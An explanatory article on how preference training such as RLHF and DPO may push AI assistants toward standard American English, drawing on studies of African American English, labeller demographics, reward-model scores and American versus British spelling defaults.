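# How preference training moves AI assistants toward standard American English, and whether they should answer in a user's dialect

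## What are standard English, dialect and preference training?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer nearly everyone in formal standard English, usually American, whatever form of English the person uses. This comes partly from the text the models learned from. It may also come partly from preference training, a later step in which developers push a model toward replies that people (or other models) picked over alternatives. Researchers are trying to work out how much that step contributes. People also disagree about whether an assistant should answer users in their own dialect at all. Most of the evidence is about English, above all African American English (AAE), a variety that many Black Americans use and that some authors call AAVE or African American Language.

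An ordinary request for advice shows the pattern. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, wrote a message from someone who usually buys theater tickets for a sister, has heard from the boss that this month's budget is gone, and wants tips. They then made an AAE version with the same content. The wording differs in only a few spots:

| AAE version | Standard American version | Difference |
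|---|---|---|
| "my sister, who keep dragging me" | "my sister, who keeps dragging me" | no *-s* on the verb |
| "the budget been canceled" | "the budget has been canceled" | no auxiliary *has* |
| "Do y'all have any tips" | "Do you have any tips" | *y'all* for *you* |

OLMo-2-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, answered both messages in standard English. After preference training, its reply to the AAE message began by saying the situation "presents a delicate balance", and its reply to the standard message called the situation "a bit tricky". Both replies then gave numbered advice about open communication, and neither used any of the AAE features.

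A computer program produced the AAE version of the example by applying grammatical rules, and nobody rated how natural it sounds. An AAE speaker might not call a single chatbot *y'all*, for instance. The pair is therefore more useful for isolating particular features than for showing how people write.

### Dialects and the standard

A variety is a form of a language that a community shares, with its own regular grammar, vocabulary or spelling. "Dialect" means much the same, and linguists use the word without implying error. On this view, standard English is itself a dialect. In *Standard English*, the British linguist Trudgill describes it as the variety that schools teach and publishers print, with forms fixed by dictionaries and grammar books. He estimates that about 12 to 15 percent of the British population speak it natively, most of them near the top of the social scale. It has no accent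 of its own and differs from other dialects in a fairly short list of grammatical forms, several of them rather odd.

Oddly, standard English adds an ending to present-tense verbs only in the third person singular (*I go*, *you go*, *she goes*). Many other dialects use no ending for anyone or *-s* for everyone, so "My sister, who keep" in the theater message follows a simpler rule than the standard does. Standard English also uses *you* for both one person and several, while many dialects have a separate plural such as *y'all*.

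AAE verbs also mark distinctions that standard English expresses with other words. "She be talking all the time" means that she talks all the time, according to the usage notes in *Standard English and dialects*. This *be* marks a habit, so a speaker would not use it just to say that she is talking now. Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, has its own rules for small words called particles. The best known, *lah*, adds emphasis or friendliness and comes at the end of a phrase, so "Can lah" is a normal way to agree to something, but "Lah can" is not Singlish.

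Rules this regular can be written into software, and much of the research depends on that. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used a toolkit with ten such rules for turning standard American sentences into AAE. AAE speakers had judged more than 2,500 sentence pairs for the toolkit's makers, and by majority vote each rule was correct at least 91.4 percent of the time. Correct individual rules do not guarantee natural prose, though. Mire and colleagues also used a second tool, which respells words to suggest AAE pronunciation. Linguistics students who speak AAE rated its output 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

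(The American standard has almost as many names as AAE. Mire and colleagues prefer "White Mainstream English", to make the point that the habits of white Americans tend to pass for neutral. "Standard American English" and "Mainstream U.S. English" refer to the same variety.)

### Informal is not the same as dialectal

Register means a level of formality, or a style that goes with a situation. Every variety has formal and informal registers, though people often describe dialects as casual speech. Trudgill calls this "style" and uses "register" only for the vocabulary of a subject. In his examples, "The old man was bloody knackered after his long trip" is Standard English even though it contains slang, while "Father were very tired after his lengthy journey" is formal but in a northern English dialect, which uses *were* for *was*.

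Stubbs (1986) separates dialect from style less sharply, arguing that Standard English is neither merely a dialect nor a style because dialect and function overlap in it. They do overlap in practice, and Trudgill grants that English speakers conventionally use the standard on formal occasions. He claims only that nothing in the grammar requires them to.

An assistant could answer the theater message informally in Standard English ("That's rough. Talk to your sister first."), or it could use AAE grammar and stay businesslike. A user who finds the assistant stuffy has a different complaint from one who wants it to write AAE, and a change that satisfies the first may not help the second. Kou and colleagues wrote informal and formal versions of each request in Standard English, alongside the dialect versions, to measure formality and dialect separately.

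### Prestige, and the second standard

Prestige is the social standing that a variety has with listeners and institutions, and it has little to do with how well the variety communicates. Milroy (2007), in *The Ideology of the Standard Language*, compares "He was a man what didn't believe nothing" with "He was a man who didn't believe anything". The two sentences mean the same thing, but most people will rank the second higher. Milroy argues that prestige belongs first to groups of speakers, and that listeners then extend it to the forms those speakers use. In the same way, listeners stigmatise the forms that lower-status groups favour.

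English has more than one prestigious standard. British English, for example, has its own dictionaries, publishers and spellings (*colour*, *organise*), and is accepted as a standard in its own right. Kou and colleagues used earlier studies of people's attitudes to rank varieties by prestige. They placed British English at the top, Australian English in the middle, and AAE, Singlish, Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English in a stigmatized group below.

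A model that answers a British user's *colour* with *color* replaces one respected standard with another, whereas a model that answers an AAE speaker in standard American English replaces their variety with one that most institutions rank higher. Comparing the two cases helps to separate a drift toward American English from a drift toward prestige. The comparison is imperfect because the British markers in such studies are mainly spellings and the AAE markers are mainly grammar. As Kou and colleagues acknowledge, a model might treat them differently for that reason alone.

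### Standard language ideology

*Language ideologies and the consequences of standardization* (Milroy, 2001) defines standardization as the imposition of uniformity on a class of objects. Electrical plugs, for example, are standardized so that they fit the sockets, and people don't look down on the rejected designs.

People tend to believe that one variety of a language is correct and that the others are failed attempts at it. This belief is called standard language ideology. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, connects it with what the linguist Rosina Lippi-Green called the "myth of the standard language". The usual objection to the belief is that the choice of standard forms is arbitrary. Milroy gives the example of *I seen it*, which nearly everyone schooled in English hears as plainly wrong. Nothing in the structure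 of language rules it out, and it would be correct if the standard had settled on *seen* as the past tense. Samuel Johnson's eighteenth-century dictionary accepted both the spellings *soap* and *sope*.

The belief has consequences because people take it for common sense. Milroy observes that employers who could not openly reject an applicant over ethnicity or class can still openly reject one over grammar, although grammar is often a proxy for both.

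A standard is still useful, as Milroy acknowledges, because people understand it across a much wider area than local dialects, and law and commerce need predictable wording. Someone can want assistants to write in a common standard for these reasons without believing that AAE is defective. It is harder to tell whether an assistant that always writes the standard spreads that belief anyway. Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) argue in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* that it does, because constant standard output suggests that there is a superior way to communicate. They add that where assistants work worse for other varieties, users have a practical reason to switch to the standard. Their argument is about likely effects and needs evidence from users to support it.

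### Accommodation

People usually talk differently to different people. Communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles and others have developed since the 1970s, describes how they adjust. Speakers may talk more like the other person (convergence), accentuate the differences between them (divergence), or carry on as before (maintenance).

Dragojevic, Gasiorek and Giles (2016), in *Accommodative Strategies as Core of the Theory*, illustrate divergence with a study in which an English speaker told Welsh participants that their language was dying. Most of them broadened their Welsh accents, and some began using Welsh words in their answers. For maintenance, they cite a Montreal experiment in which a woman asked bilingual pedestrians for directions. When she asked in French, nearly half of the English speakers replied in English. The standard English reply to the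 AAE theater message looks a lot like maintenance.

Convergence is upward when a speaker shifts toward a more prestigious variety and downward when the shift is toward a less prestigious one. People more often converge toward those with power over them than the reverse. In Taiwan, for example, salespeople adjusted to shoppers more than shoppers did to them. *A new approach to the dynamics of speech*, an early statement of the theory, treats the other person's social power as perhaps the most important influence on how strongly someone converges. In the theory's terms, an assistant that answered AAE in AAE would be converging downward, which people do less often.

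Speakers can also misjudge how to converge. Gallois, Ogay and Giles (2005), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, describe conversations between people of unequal status in which the high-status speakers slowed down and made their accents less standard, while the low-status speakers sped up and made theirs more standard. Both sides thought they were converging, but by objective measures they were moving apart, because each had adjusted to a stereotype of the other. Such stereotypes often cause over-accommodation, which means going past the other person's actual usage. Listeners judge the speaker's motive as well as how closely the speech matches their own, and they welcome convergence when it seems well meant and stops at a comfortable distance.

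People converge to win approval or to make themselves understood. The theory's terms describe a language model's output well enough without assuming that the model has either motive. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) found that models converge strongly on the style of a conversation, though less so after instruction tuning. They measured features such as reply length and function words, not dialect.

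The explanation is less settled. If models have absorbed the human pattern from their training text, they should converge toward prestigious varieties but not stigmatized ones. Psychologists who attribute convergence to priming, the tendency to reuse what one has just heard, would expect equal convergence toward every variety. Kou and colleagues set out to test these competing predictions.

### How the training works

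Developers train a chat model in several stages. In pretraining, they train it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, adjusting its parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to whatever token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions. Given the theater message, it might add another paragraph to the message instead of replying.

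Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. People write example replies, and further training makes the model imitate them. The classic account, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), describes InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. The fine-tuning set had roughly 13,000 prompts, and more than 96 percent of the data overall was in English.

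In the next stage, preference training, the InstructGPT labellers ranked four to nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, which yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. They agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. The method is appealing partly because judging replies is usually easier than writing good ones. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that it fits a model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people" and not to human values in general, so it matters who does the labelling.

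The comparisons need turning into something a computer can optimize. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard mathematics. Let $x$ be a prompt and $y_1$ and $y_2$ two replies to it. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each reply has a hidden score, or reward, $r^*(x,y)$. Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the rewards of the two replies. The probability of a labeller preferring $y_1$ is then

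$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. It is one half when the rewards are equal and approaches one as the gap widens. Nobody can observe $r^*$, so developers train a second network, the reward model $r_\phi$ (with parameters $\phi$), to give scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

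The chat model then trains against those scores. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen reference model, normally the one that came out of SFT. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

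The first term is the average reward over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and replies that the model generates. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's replies, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to replies. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, a model can start producing odd text that the reward model scores too highly, or repeat a few high-scoring replies. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because it uses reinforcement learning for the optimization.

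This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi_r$ is the best possible model for a reward function $r$. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of the numerator over all possible replies, makes the probabilities add up to one. The best model's probability for each reply is therefore proportional to the reference model's probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

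An example with invented numbers shows how much $\beta$ matters. Suppose labellers see two equally helpful replies to the theater message, one standard and one in AAE, and pick the standard one 60 percent of the time. Under Bradley-Terry the reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. Suppose also that the reference model was equally likely to give either reply. With $\beta = 1$, the best model picks the standard reply over the AAE one 60 percent of the time, as the labellers did. With $\beta = 0.1$, it does so about 98 percent of the time (odds of about 58 to 1). A reply that the reference model almost never gives will stay rare unless its reward is very high.

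Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets to the same solution without a separate reward model. They rearranged the formula above to express the reward through the model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, but it is the same for every reply to a given prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards. So it cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimize directly on a fixed set of comparisons:

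$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \text{average of } -\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)$$

The average is over all the comparisons, where $y_w$ is the winning reply and $y_l$ is the losing one. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between zero and one. The implicit reward, $h(y) = \beta \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, is positive for replies that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. Each step raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, with the largest effect on pairs where the loser still has the higher implicit reward.

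The implicit reward is useful for studying dialect because it can be computed even for replies the finished model would never write unprompted. With the models from before and after a DPO stage, anyone can take two replies that differ only in *keep* and *keeps* and compute which one the training favoured. Kou and colleagues do this with families of open models whose developers released every stage. Many of those models go through one more stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which bases the reward on an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right.

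### What training does and what a model should do

Researchers can largely determine what training does to a model's English by comparing training stages, but whether an assistant should reply to the theater message in AAE is a question about values. Someone who prizes a common standard could be glad of the default even if preference training caused all of it, and an AAE speaker who finds the replies cold would have the same complaint even if it caused none. The facts bear on the choice only because developers need to know what they would have to change and what else might change with it. Kou and colleagues measured the asymmetry between varieties but decline to say what the right behaviour would be, leaving that decision to the people who speak them.

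## How can preference training make standard American English the default?

Preference training could push replies toward standard American English in several ways, most of which don't require anyone to dislike dialect. Labellers may mistake dialect for bad writing, or follow instructions that favour polished prose. If another model does the labelling, the assistant may pick up that model's habits. A preference for long, neatly formatted answers may also favour formal English, and the data may contain too few dialect prompts for the assistant to learn to reply any other way. Researchers have measured parts of these effects, but much of how labellers' choices shape the finished model's dialect is still conjecture.

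Preference data can't be the only reason models default to American rather than British English. Where the two differ, about three quarters of the text that models learn from in pretraining is already American.

### How a weak preference could have a large effect

The formula for the best possible model shows why a faint preference might matter. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that before preference training a model answers AAE messages in AAE 20 percent of the time and in standard English otherwise. The odds of a dialect reply are then 20 to 80, or 0.25. If standard replies earn a reward that is higher by $\Delta$, and the replies are otherwise equal, the best model's odds are

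$$\text{odds of a dialect reply} = 0.25 \times e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

With a gap of 0.2 and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential is $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135. The odds fall to 0.034, so dialect replies drop from 20 percent to about 3.3 percent. A gap of 0.5 cuts them to about 0.17 percent, or one reply in 600.

| Reward gap | How often labellers pick the standard reply | Dialect replies, β = 1 | Dialect replies, β = 0.1 |
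|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 17% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 13% | 0.17% |

A developer reading through the comparisons would probably not notice that labellers picked the standard reply 55 percent of the time.

These figures are calculated for the theoretical optimum, and real training can stop far short of it. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes an early assistant from Anthropic, used 0.001. At that setting, a reward gap of 0.2 would in theory divide the odds of a dialect reply by $e^{200}$, which no training run comes close to. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. This keeps the model closer to ordinary writing, and the formula doesn't account for it.

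The same arithmetic can also favour dialect. If only 1 percent of a model's replies were in dialect but labellers preferred those replies 61 percent of the time, the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ would be an even split. But labellers can reward dialect only when they see it, and they would seldom see it from a model that uses it in one reply out of a hundred.

### Who were the labellers?

Both papers surveyed their labellers, and the answers only partly support the simple explanation that American companies hired American labellers, who liked American English.

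| | InstructGPT labellers | Anthropic, general workers | Anthropic, "select" workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number who answered | 19 | 115 | 28 |
| Nationality | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | No question | No question |
| White | 31.6% | 81.7% | 67.9% |
| Black | 10.5% | 8.7% | 3.6% |
| College degree or higher | 89.4% | 64.3% | 71.4% |

About half of OpenAI's 40 or so contractors answered the InstructGPT survey, so the 17 percent who were American amounted to about three people. Other respondents came from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe, apparently one from each. The contractors who didn't answer may have had a different mix of nationalities, but the survey suggests that most of the people who ranked replies for InstructGPT were not American.

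This explanation fits Anthropic better. Bai and colleagues recruited their general workers in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Mechanical Turk workers also made up about half of the select group, which got the high-priority work, and supplied 80 to 85 percent of that group's comparisons in a typical week. The team had also tried international workers but judged their data "considerably lower" in quality, based on spot-checks rather than a systematic study.

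Nationality is a poor guide to which variety of English someone prefers. Schools in the Philippines, for example, have taught a largely American form of English since the period of US rule, so a Filipino labeller may well favour American spelling. Neither survey covered which varieties the labellers spoke.

How the companies chose their labellers may matter more. OpenAI's researchers ranked a set of replies themselves and looked for candidates who agreed with them at least 75 percent of the time. They also scored candidates' own written answers and looked for an average of about 6 out of 7. Anthropic's researchers guessed that people who wrote well would judge well, so they picked their select workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. A labeller from Dhaka who passes such a test has shown that they can match the preferences of researchers in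 San Francisco. These tests probably favoured fluent writers of standard English, but neither team recorded whether they did.

The pool has since widened. By January 2024, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), ChatGPT users in 193 countries could give feedback on its replies, though OpenAI has disclosed little about how it collects and uses this feedback.

### Labellers who take dialect for error

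A labeller might compare two equally useful replies to the theater message, one of which includes the phrase "your sister, who keep dragging you". If the labeller reads *keep* as a typo, they will vote for the other reply, perhaps without ever thinking about AAE or the people who speak it. Marking the reply down for what looks like a mistake is an ordinary example of standard language ideology.

To measure labellers' dialect preferences directly, researchers would need to show them pairs of replies that differ only in dialect. Mire and colleagues tested reward models instead, but a reward model's scores reflect both the labellers' choices and what the network learned before training on them. Anthropic, for instance, trained its reward models on comparisons made from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training them on crowdworkers' choices.

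Chatbots overuse words such as *delve* and *intricate*, and Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether human feedback is responsible. They had two versions of a small Llama model from Meta, one from before instruction tuning and preference training and one from after, continue 9,853 medical abstracts written in 2020. The later version used *nuanced* 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the earlier one, and the verb *underscore* 124.9 times, compared with 4.3.

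They then built 30 pairs of abstracts. Both abstracts in a pair had the same content and about the same length, but one used many of these words and the other used few. They recruited 400 raters, 90 percent of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire labellers in such regions. After they removed careless and hurried raters, 4,039 ratings remained. Raters chose the version with more of these words 52.4 percent of the time.

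This margin is slim, and the evidence for it is weaker than a simple significance test (p < 0.01) suggests. That test treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same 52.4 percent, but they tested that figure against zero rather than an even split. Their numbers imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only about 1.5 standard errors from an even split. If the preference is real, it corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. At $\beta = 0.1$, that gap would in theory multiply the odds of the version with more of the words by 2.6.

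Some commentators have guessed that words like *delve* are common in the English of African labellers. If so, human feedback would be spreading their dialect, but Juzek and Ward report that follow-up work has not supported this. They also suggest that age could matter, because labellers tend to be young and most of the words were already spreading before chatbots arrived. Hurried raters skimming unfamiliar text may also treat certain words as a sign of quality. They could easily treat standard grammar the same way, but the experiment did not vary grammar.

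### Instructions that reward polish

Neither team published any instruction for labellers to prefer standard English. Some of OpenAI's guidance is instead to use "clear language" and be sensitive to users outside the United States, for example by not assuming that "football" means the American game. These excerpts come from the instructions for OpenAI's final evaluations, and the wording changed during the project.

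For borderline cases, OpenAI asked its labellers which reply they would rather get from a customer assistant. The labelling form also had a box for marking a reply as inappropriate for a customer assistant. Many people expect customer service in formal standard English, so a labeller could reasonably mark a reply down for using African American English (AAE) grammar, even if the user was an AAE speaker.

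Anthropic mostly let its workers decide what "helpful" meant. The AI was supposed to be polite and friendly, and to help as a friend or subject expert would. A friend might answer the theater message in AAE, but most people probably imagine an expert writing standard English. The researchers also sent select workers suggestions, including asking the model to make a Reddit post read like a professional piece in the *New York Times*. The best answer to that request is in polished standard English. It is unclear whether such examples make a model's writing more polished when nobody has asked for polish.

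Some of the polish came before reinforcement learning. Anthropic's researchers had a prompt that showed the assistant in sample conversations, and one version described it as trying to be "polite, honest, sophisticated", among other things. They trained the model to respond as though a prompt like this came before every conversation. Even if the labellers had no preference for polish, they would have been comparing replies from a model that already leaned toward it.

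This mechanism is therefore plausible but untested. To test it, researchers could give two groups of labellers different instructions, train a model on each group's choices, and compare the dialect of the models' replies, which neither team did.

### Labels made by other models

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often have a strong model compare replies instead. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) studied four open chat models from 2023. Three of them (Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr) learned from GPT-4's preferences, and only Llama 2 Chat learned from people's. If GPT-4 preferred replies that sounded like its own, those three models would have learned its standard English without any human expressing a view on dialect.

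AI labelling is clearly common, but Ryan and colleagues did not test whether GPT-4 rates some dialects above others. They did test Starling's reward model for bias between countries, using replies in which the assistant claimed to come from different countries. The model gave higher scores for English-speaking Western countries and lower ones for countries in the Middle East and Africa. On 554 opinionated questions about countries, taken from Reddit, it rated 99.4 percent of the other countries more negatively than the United States, on average. Yet the chat model trained on its scores did not seem to pick up this bias, so a reward model's dialect bias might not carry over either.

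### Length and format

The evidence covers only the first half of this route. According to earlier studies that Ryan and colleagues cite, RLHF makes replies longer and more assertive. Juzek and Ward cite work in which raters put style before content. They also cite a study in which labellers' slight preferences about features such as bold type and emoji led to large differences in what models wrote. Labellers don't need encouragement to behave this way. OpenAI's guidance warned against overly long or rambling answers, and Anthropic's against "unnecessary chatter".

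The second half is that long, structured answers bring formal standard English with them. This fits the numbered list in the reply to the theater message. Numbered advice on the web is mostly written in edited standard prose, so a model that learns to produce more numbered advice may also produce more standard English. But a numbered list can also use AAE grammar. To find out how much this route contributes, someone would have to vary the dialect while holding length and layout fixed, then vary length and layout while holding the dialect fixed.

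### Too few dialect prompts

A model can learn to answer dialect in dialect only if something in its training rewards that. If nearly all the prompts are in standard English, training adjusts the model to give good replies in standard English. Because the same parameters produce every reply, the model is likely to answer AAE prompts in standard English too. This can happen even if nobody favors standard English when judging replies to AAE prompts, because the training includes so few of them.

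Early developers knew little about how much dialect their data contained. OpenAI used an automatic classifier to sort about 110,000 examples by language, which puts both *she be talking* and *she is talking* under English. Later researchers have counted dialect prompts in open preference data and found few.

The candidate replies matter as well as the prompts. In both projects, labellers mostly chose between replies that a model had written. If both replies are in standard English, the choice can teach the model about tone or accuracy but nothing directly about dialect. Anthropic let some workers edit a reply and counted the edited version as the winner, but those edits made up less than 10 percent of the data from the project's last phase.

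Results for whole languages suggest that small amounts of data can improve how well a model handles a language. Tülu's developers meant its fine-tuning data to be English, but Ryan and colleagues found that 13.1 percent of it was in other languages, and the model got better at answering questions in most of the languages they tested. It got worse in Bengali, which had only 71 examples. These results concern fine-tuning data, not preference data, and Bengali is much further from English than AAE is. In the same study, the gap in how well models *understood* US, Indian and Nigerian English also emerged mainly during fine-tuning.

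### The default was American before anyone chose a reply

In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) traced American and British English from the training data to finished replies. They compiled 1,813 pairs of equivalent forms, 1,538 that differ in spelling (*color* and *colour*) and 275 that differ in vocabulary (*elevator* and *lift*). Both forms in each pair are standard English, so the study addresses the default to American over British English, not the loss of AAE or Singlish.

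A word list misses differences such as *on the weekend* and *at the weekend*, so they also developed a score called DiAlign. It breaks a text into every overlapping run of two to five words and discards runs that contain names or consist only of very common words. For each remaining phrase, it looks up how often the phrase occurs in American and in British books, using Google's collections for 1950 to 2022. Call these frequencies $f_A$ and $f_B$. The phrase then counts toward the variety in which it is more common, with a weight of

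$$\left|\log_2 \frac{f_A}{f_B}\right| \times \frac{|f_A - f_B|}{f_A + f_B}$$

For example, a phrase four times as common in American books adds $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$ to the American total. If the phrase contains a word from the list of pairs, it adds half as much again, or 1.8. The text's American score is the American total divided by the sum of both totals. DiAlign classifies the text as American if this score is above one half.

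The classification was right for 93.18 percent of 1,500 short news passages, half from HuffPost and half from the BBC. The two outlets also differ in topics and house style, which could have made the task easier.

Nayeem and Rafiei then examined six collections of pretraining text. The first two columns below give the American share for the listed pairs. The last column gives the share of 10,000 documents sampled from each collection that DiAlign classified as American.

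| Pretraining text | Spelling | Vocabulary | DiAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus (novels) | 86.8% | 75.0% | 79.9% |
| Wikipedia | 72.9% | 61.4% | 72.2% |
| C4 (web pages) | 75.1% | 67.0% | 73.7% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb (web pages) | 77.3% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| RedPajama (mixed) | 76.0% | 66.1% | 72.4% |
| Dolma (mixed) | 77.3% | 67.8% | 75.1% |

A model trained only to predict this text would write *color* more often than *colour* with no further encouragement.

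The later data have a similar slant. Across 21 public datasets for fine-tuning and preference training, Nayeem and Rafiei counted 28.9 million uses of the listed forms, of which 76.17 percent were American. The share was 80.94 percent in the datasets for preferences, reward models and safety. Every dataset had an American majority, from 65.29 percent in Databricks Dolly to 89.72 percent in WizardLM Evol-Instruct.

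The study gives one figure per dataset, so the 80.94 percent covers winning and losing replies together and doesn't show whether training would push directly toward American forms. It would do so only if those forms were more common among the winners. If both replies in a comparison use *color*, the labeller's choice doesn't indicate a spelling preference.

Comparing the individual datasets also gives no sign that American labellers make the data more American. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) described its labellers as "more likely to be White and American", yet its data are 73.18 percent American by this count, the second-lowest share of the nine preference, reward and safety datasets. Anthropic's data, largely from workers in the United States, are 78.87 percent American, also below the group's average. A safety dataset from Peking University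 has the highest share, at 86.86 percent. The comparison is rough because the datasets cover different subjects and models wrote many of the replies.

There is no clear sign that AI-written text is the cause, either. Alpaca and ShareGPT, two datasets of AI-written replies, are about 85 percent American, but a third, OpenOrca, is only 71.79 percent. Open Assistant, which people wrote, is 83.08 percent American.

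### From the data to the reply

The slant also shows up in tokenizers, the programs that cut text into pieces for a model to read. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the average American spelling on the list into 2.65 pieces and the average British one into 2.77. For vocabulary pairs, the figures are 2.21 and 2.57. Of the nine tokenizers Nayeem and Rafiei tested, eight split British spellings into more pieces on average, and all nine did so for British vocabulary. British spellings often have an extra letter, which may account for some of the difference. Developers reuse one another's tokenizers. StableLM-2 comes from a British company, but its tokenizer splits every word on the list exactly as GPT-4's does.

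Sentence probabilities are more informative about preference training, because Nayeem and Rafiei measured them in five model families both before and after post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. They used pairs of sentences such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour", kept only pairs with equal numbers of tokens, and calculated the probability each model assigned to each sentence. The table shows how much lower the log probability per token was for the British version, in natural-log units.

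| Model family | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.189 | 0.264 |
| StableLM | 0.210 | 0.400 |
| Ministral | 0.213 | 0.234 |
| Gemma | 0.226 | 0.340 |
| Falcon3 | 0.303 | 0.420 |

In a six-token sentence, a gap of 0.2 makes the American version about 3.3 times as probable as the British one, and a gap of 0.4 makes it 11 times as probable.

The middle column is the best evidence that the American default begins before preference training. All five models already assigned British spellings lower probability than American ones before any fine-tuning. The gap then grew in every family, apparently because of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning could be the cause just as easily as preference training, and the two columns don't separate their effects.

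Post-training could widen the gap without favouring American spelling. Bai and colleagues noticed that RLHF made their models' output much less varied. In a test of gender bias, their RLHF models behaved much like earlier versions running at a "temperature" of about 0.6. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable words, and lower values exaggerate existing differences. At 0.6, a 75 to 25 split between *color* and *colour* becomes 86 to 14, and the gaps in the table would grow by a factor of about 1.7. They actually grew by factors of 1.1 to 1.9. This general sharpening would also make rare dialect forms rarer. It could explain much of the increase in the table, though nobody has checked whether it does.

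To test finished replies, Nayeem and Rafiei asked ten chat models 600 questions. Half were search queries with encyclopedic answers, and half came from a Reddit forum for plain explanations. They removed any question that contained a word from their list and asked for 50-word answers. When the prompt asked only for "English", DiAlign classified 66 to 79 percent of the answers as American, depending on the model.

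This is close to the 72 to 80 percent for pretraining documents on the same score. Short answers and web pages are very different, so the match may be partly coincidence. But it gives no reason to think these chat models write much more American English than the text they learned from.

Asking for British English only partly helped. GPT-4o's American share fell from 79 to 45 percent on the search queries and from 77 to 35 percent on the Reddit questions, and the other larger models changed by similar amounts. Three small models barely changed, including the British StableLM-2, which went from 74 to 70 percent on the search queries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two of the larger models, are now well out of date, and newer models may follow such a request more closely.

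Nayeem and Rafiei avoid saying how much of the default each stage causes. To find out, they suggest retraining models on rebalanced data, replacing the tokenizer, or changing the post-training, while keeping everything else the same.

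## Do reward models mark down dialect?

Reward models give lower scores to replies that software has rewritten in AAE, even when the user's message is also in AAE. Results were mixed for text written by people. Reward models may therefore be marking down clumsy rewriting as well as dialect, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes from the published tests.

These scores matter because they stand in for labellers' choices during a chat model's training. Researchers can easily study them by giving a reward model the same reply in two dialects and comparing the scores. Nearly all of this work uses open reward models, and the private ones behind commercial assistants may behave differently.

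### One benchmark in two dialects

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters, built on language models from 2023 and 2024. Twelve are conventional reward models, which output a score directly. The other five are chat models trained with DPO, whose implicit rewards serve as scores.

The test items came from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better reply and a worse one. People picked the better reply for some items, while others pair a strong model's reply with a weak model's. Mire and colleagues removed items that contained code, which translation would have broken, and kept 1,843. They then converted the prompts and replies to AAE with the two tools described earlier, one for grammar and one for spelling.

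A reward model gets an item right if it gives the better reply the higher score. On average, the 17 models got 78 percent of the standard items right and 74 percent of the AAE ones. Every model did worse on the AAE items, by 1 to 7 points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

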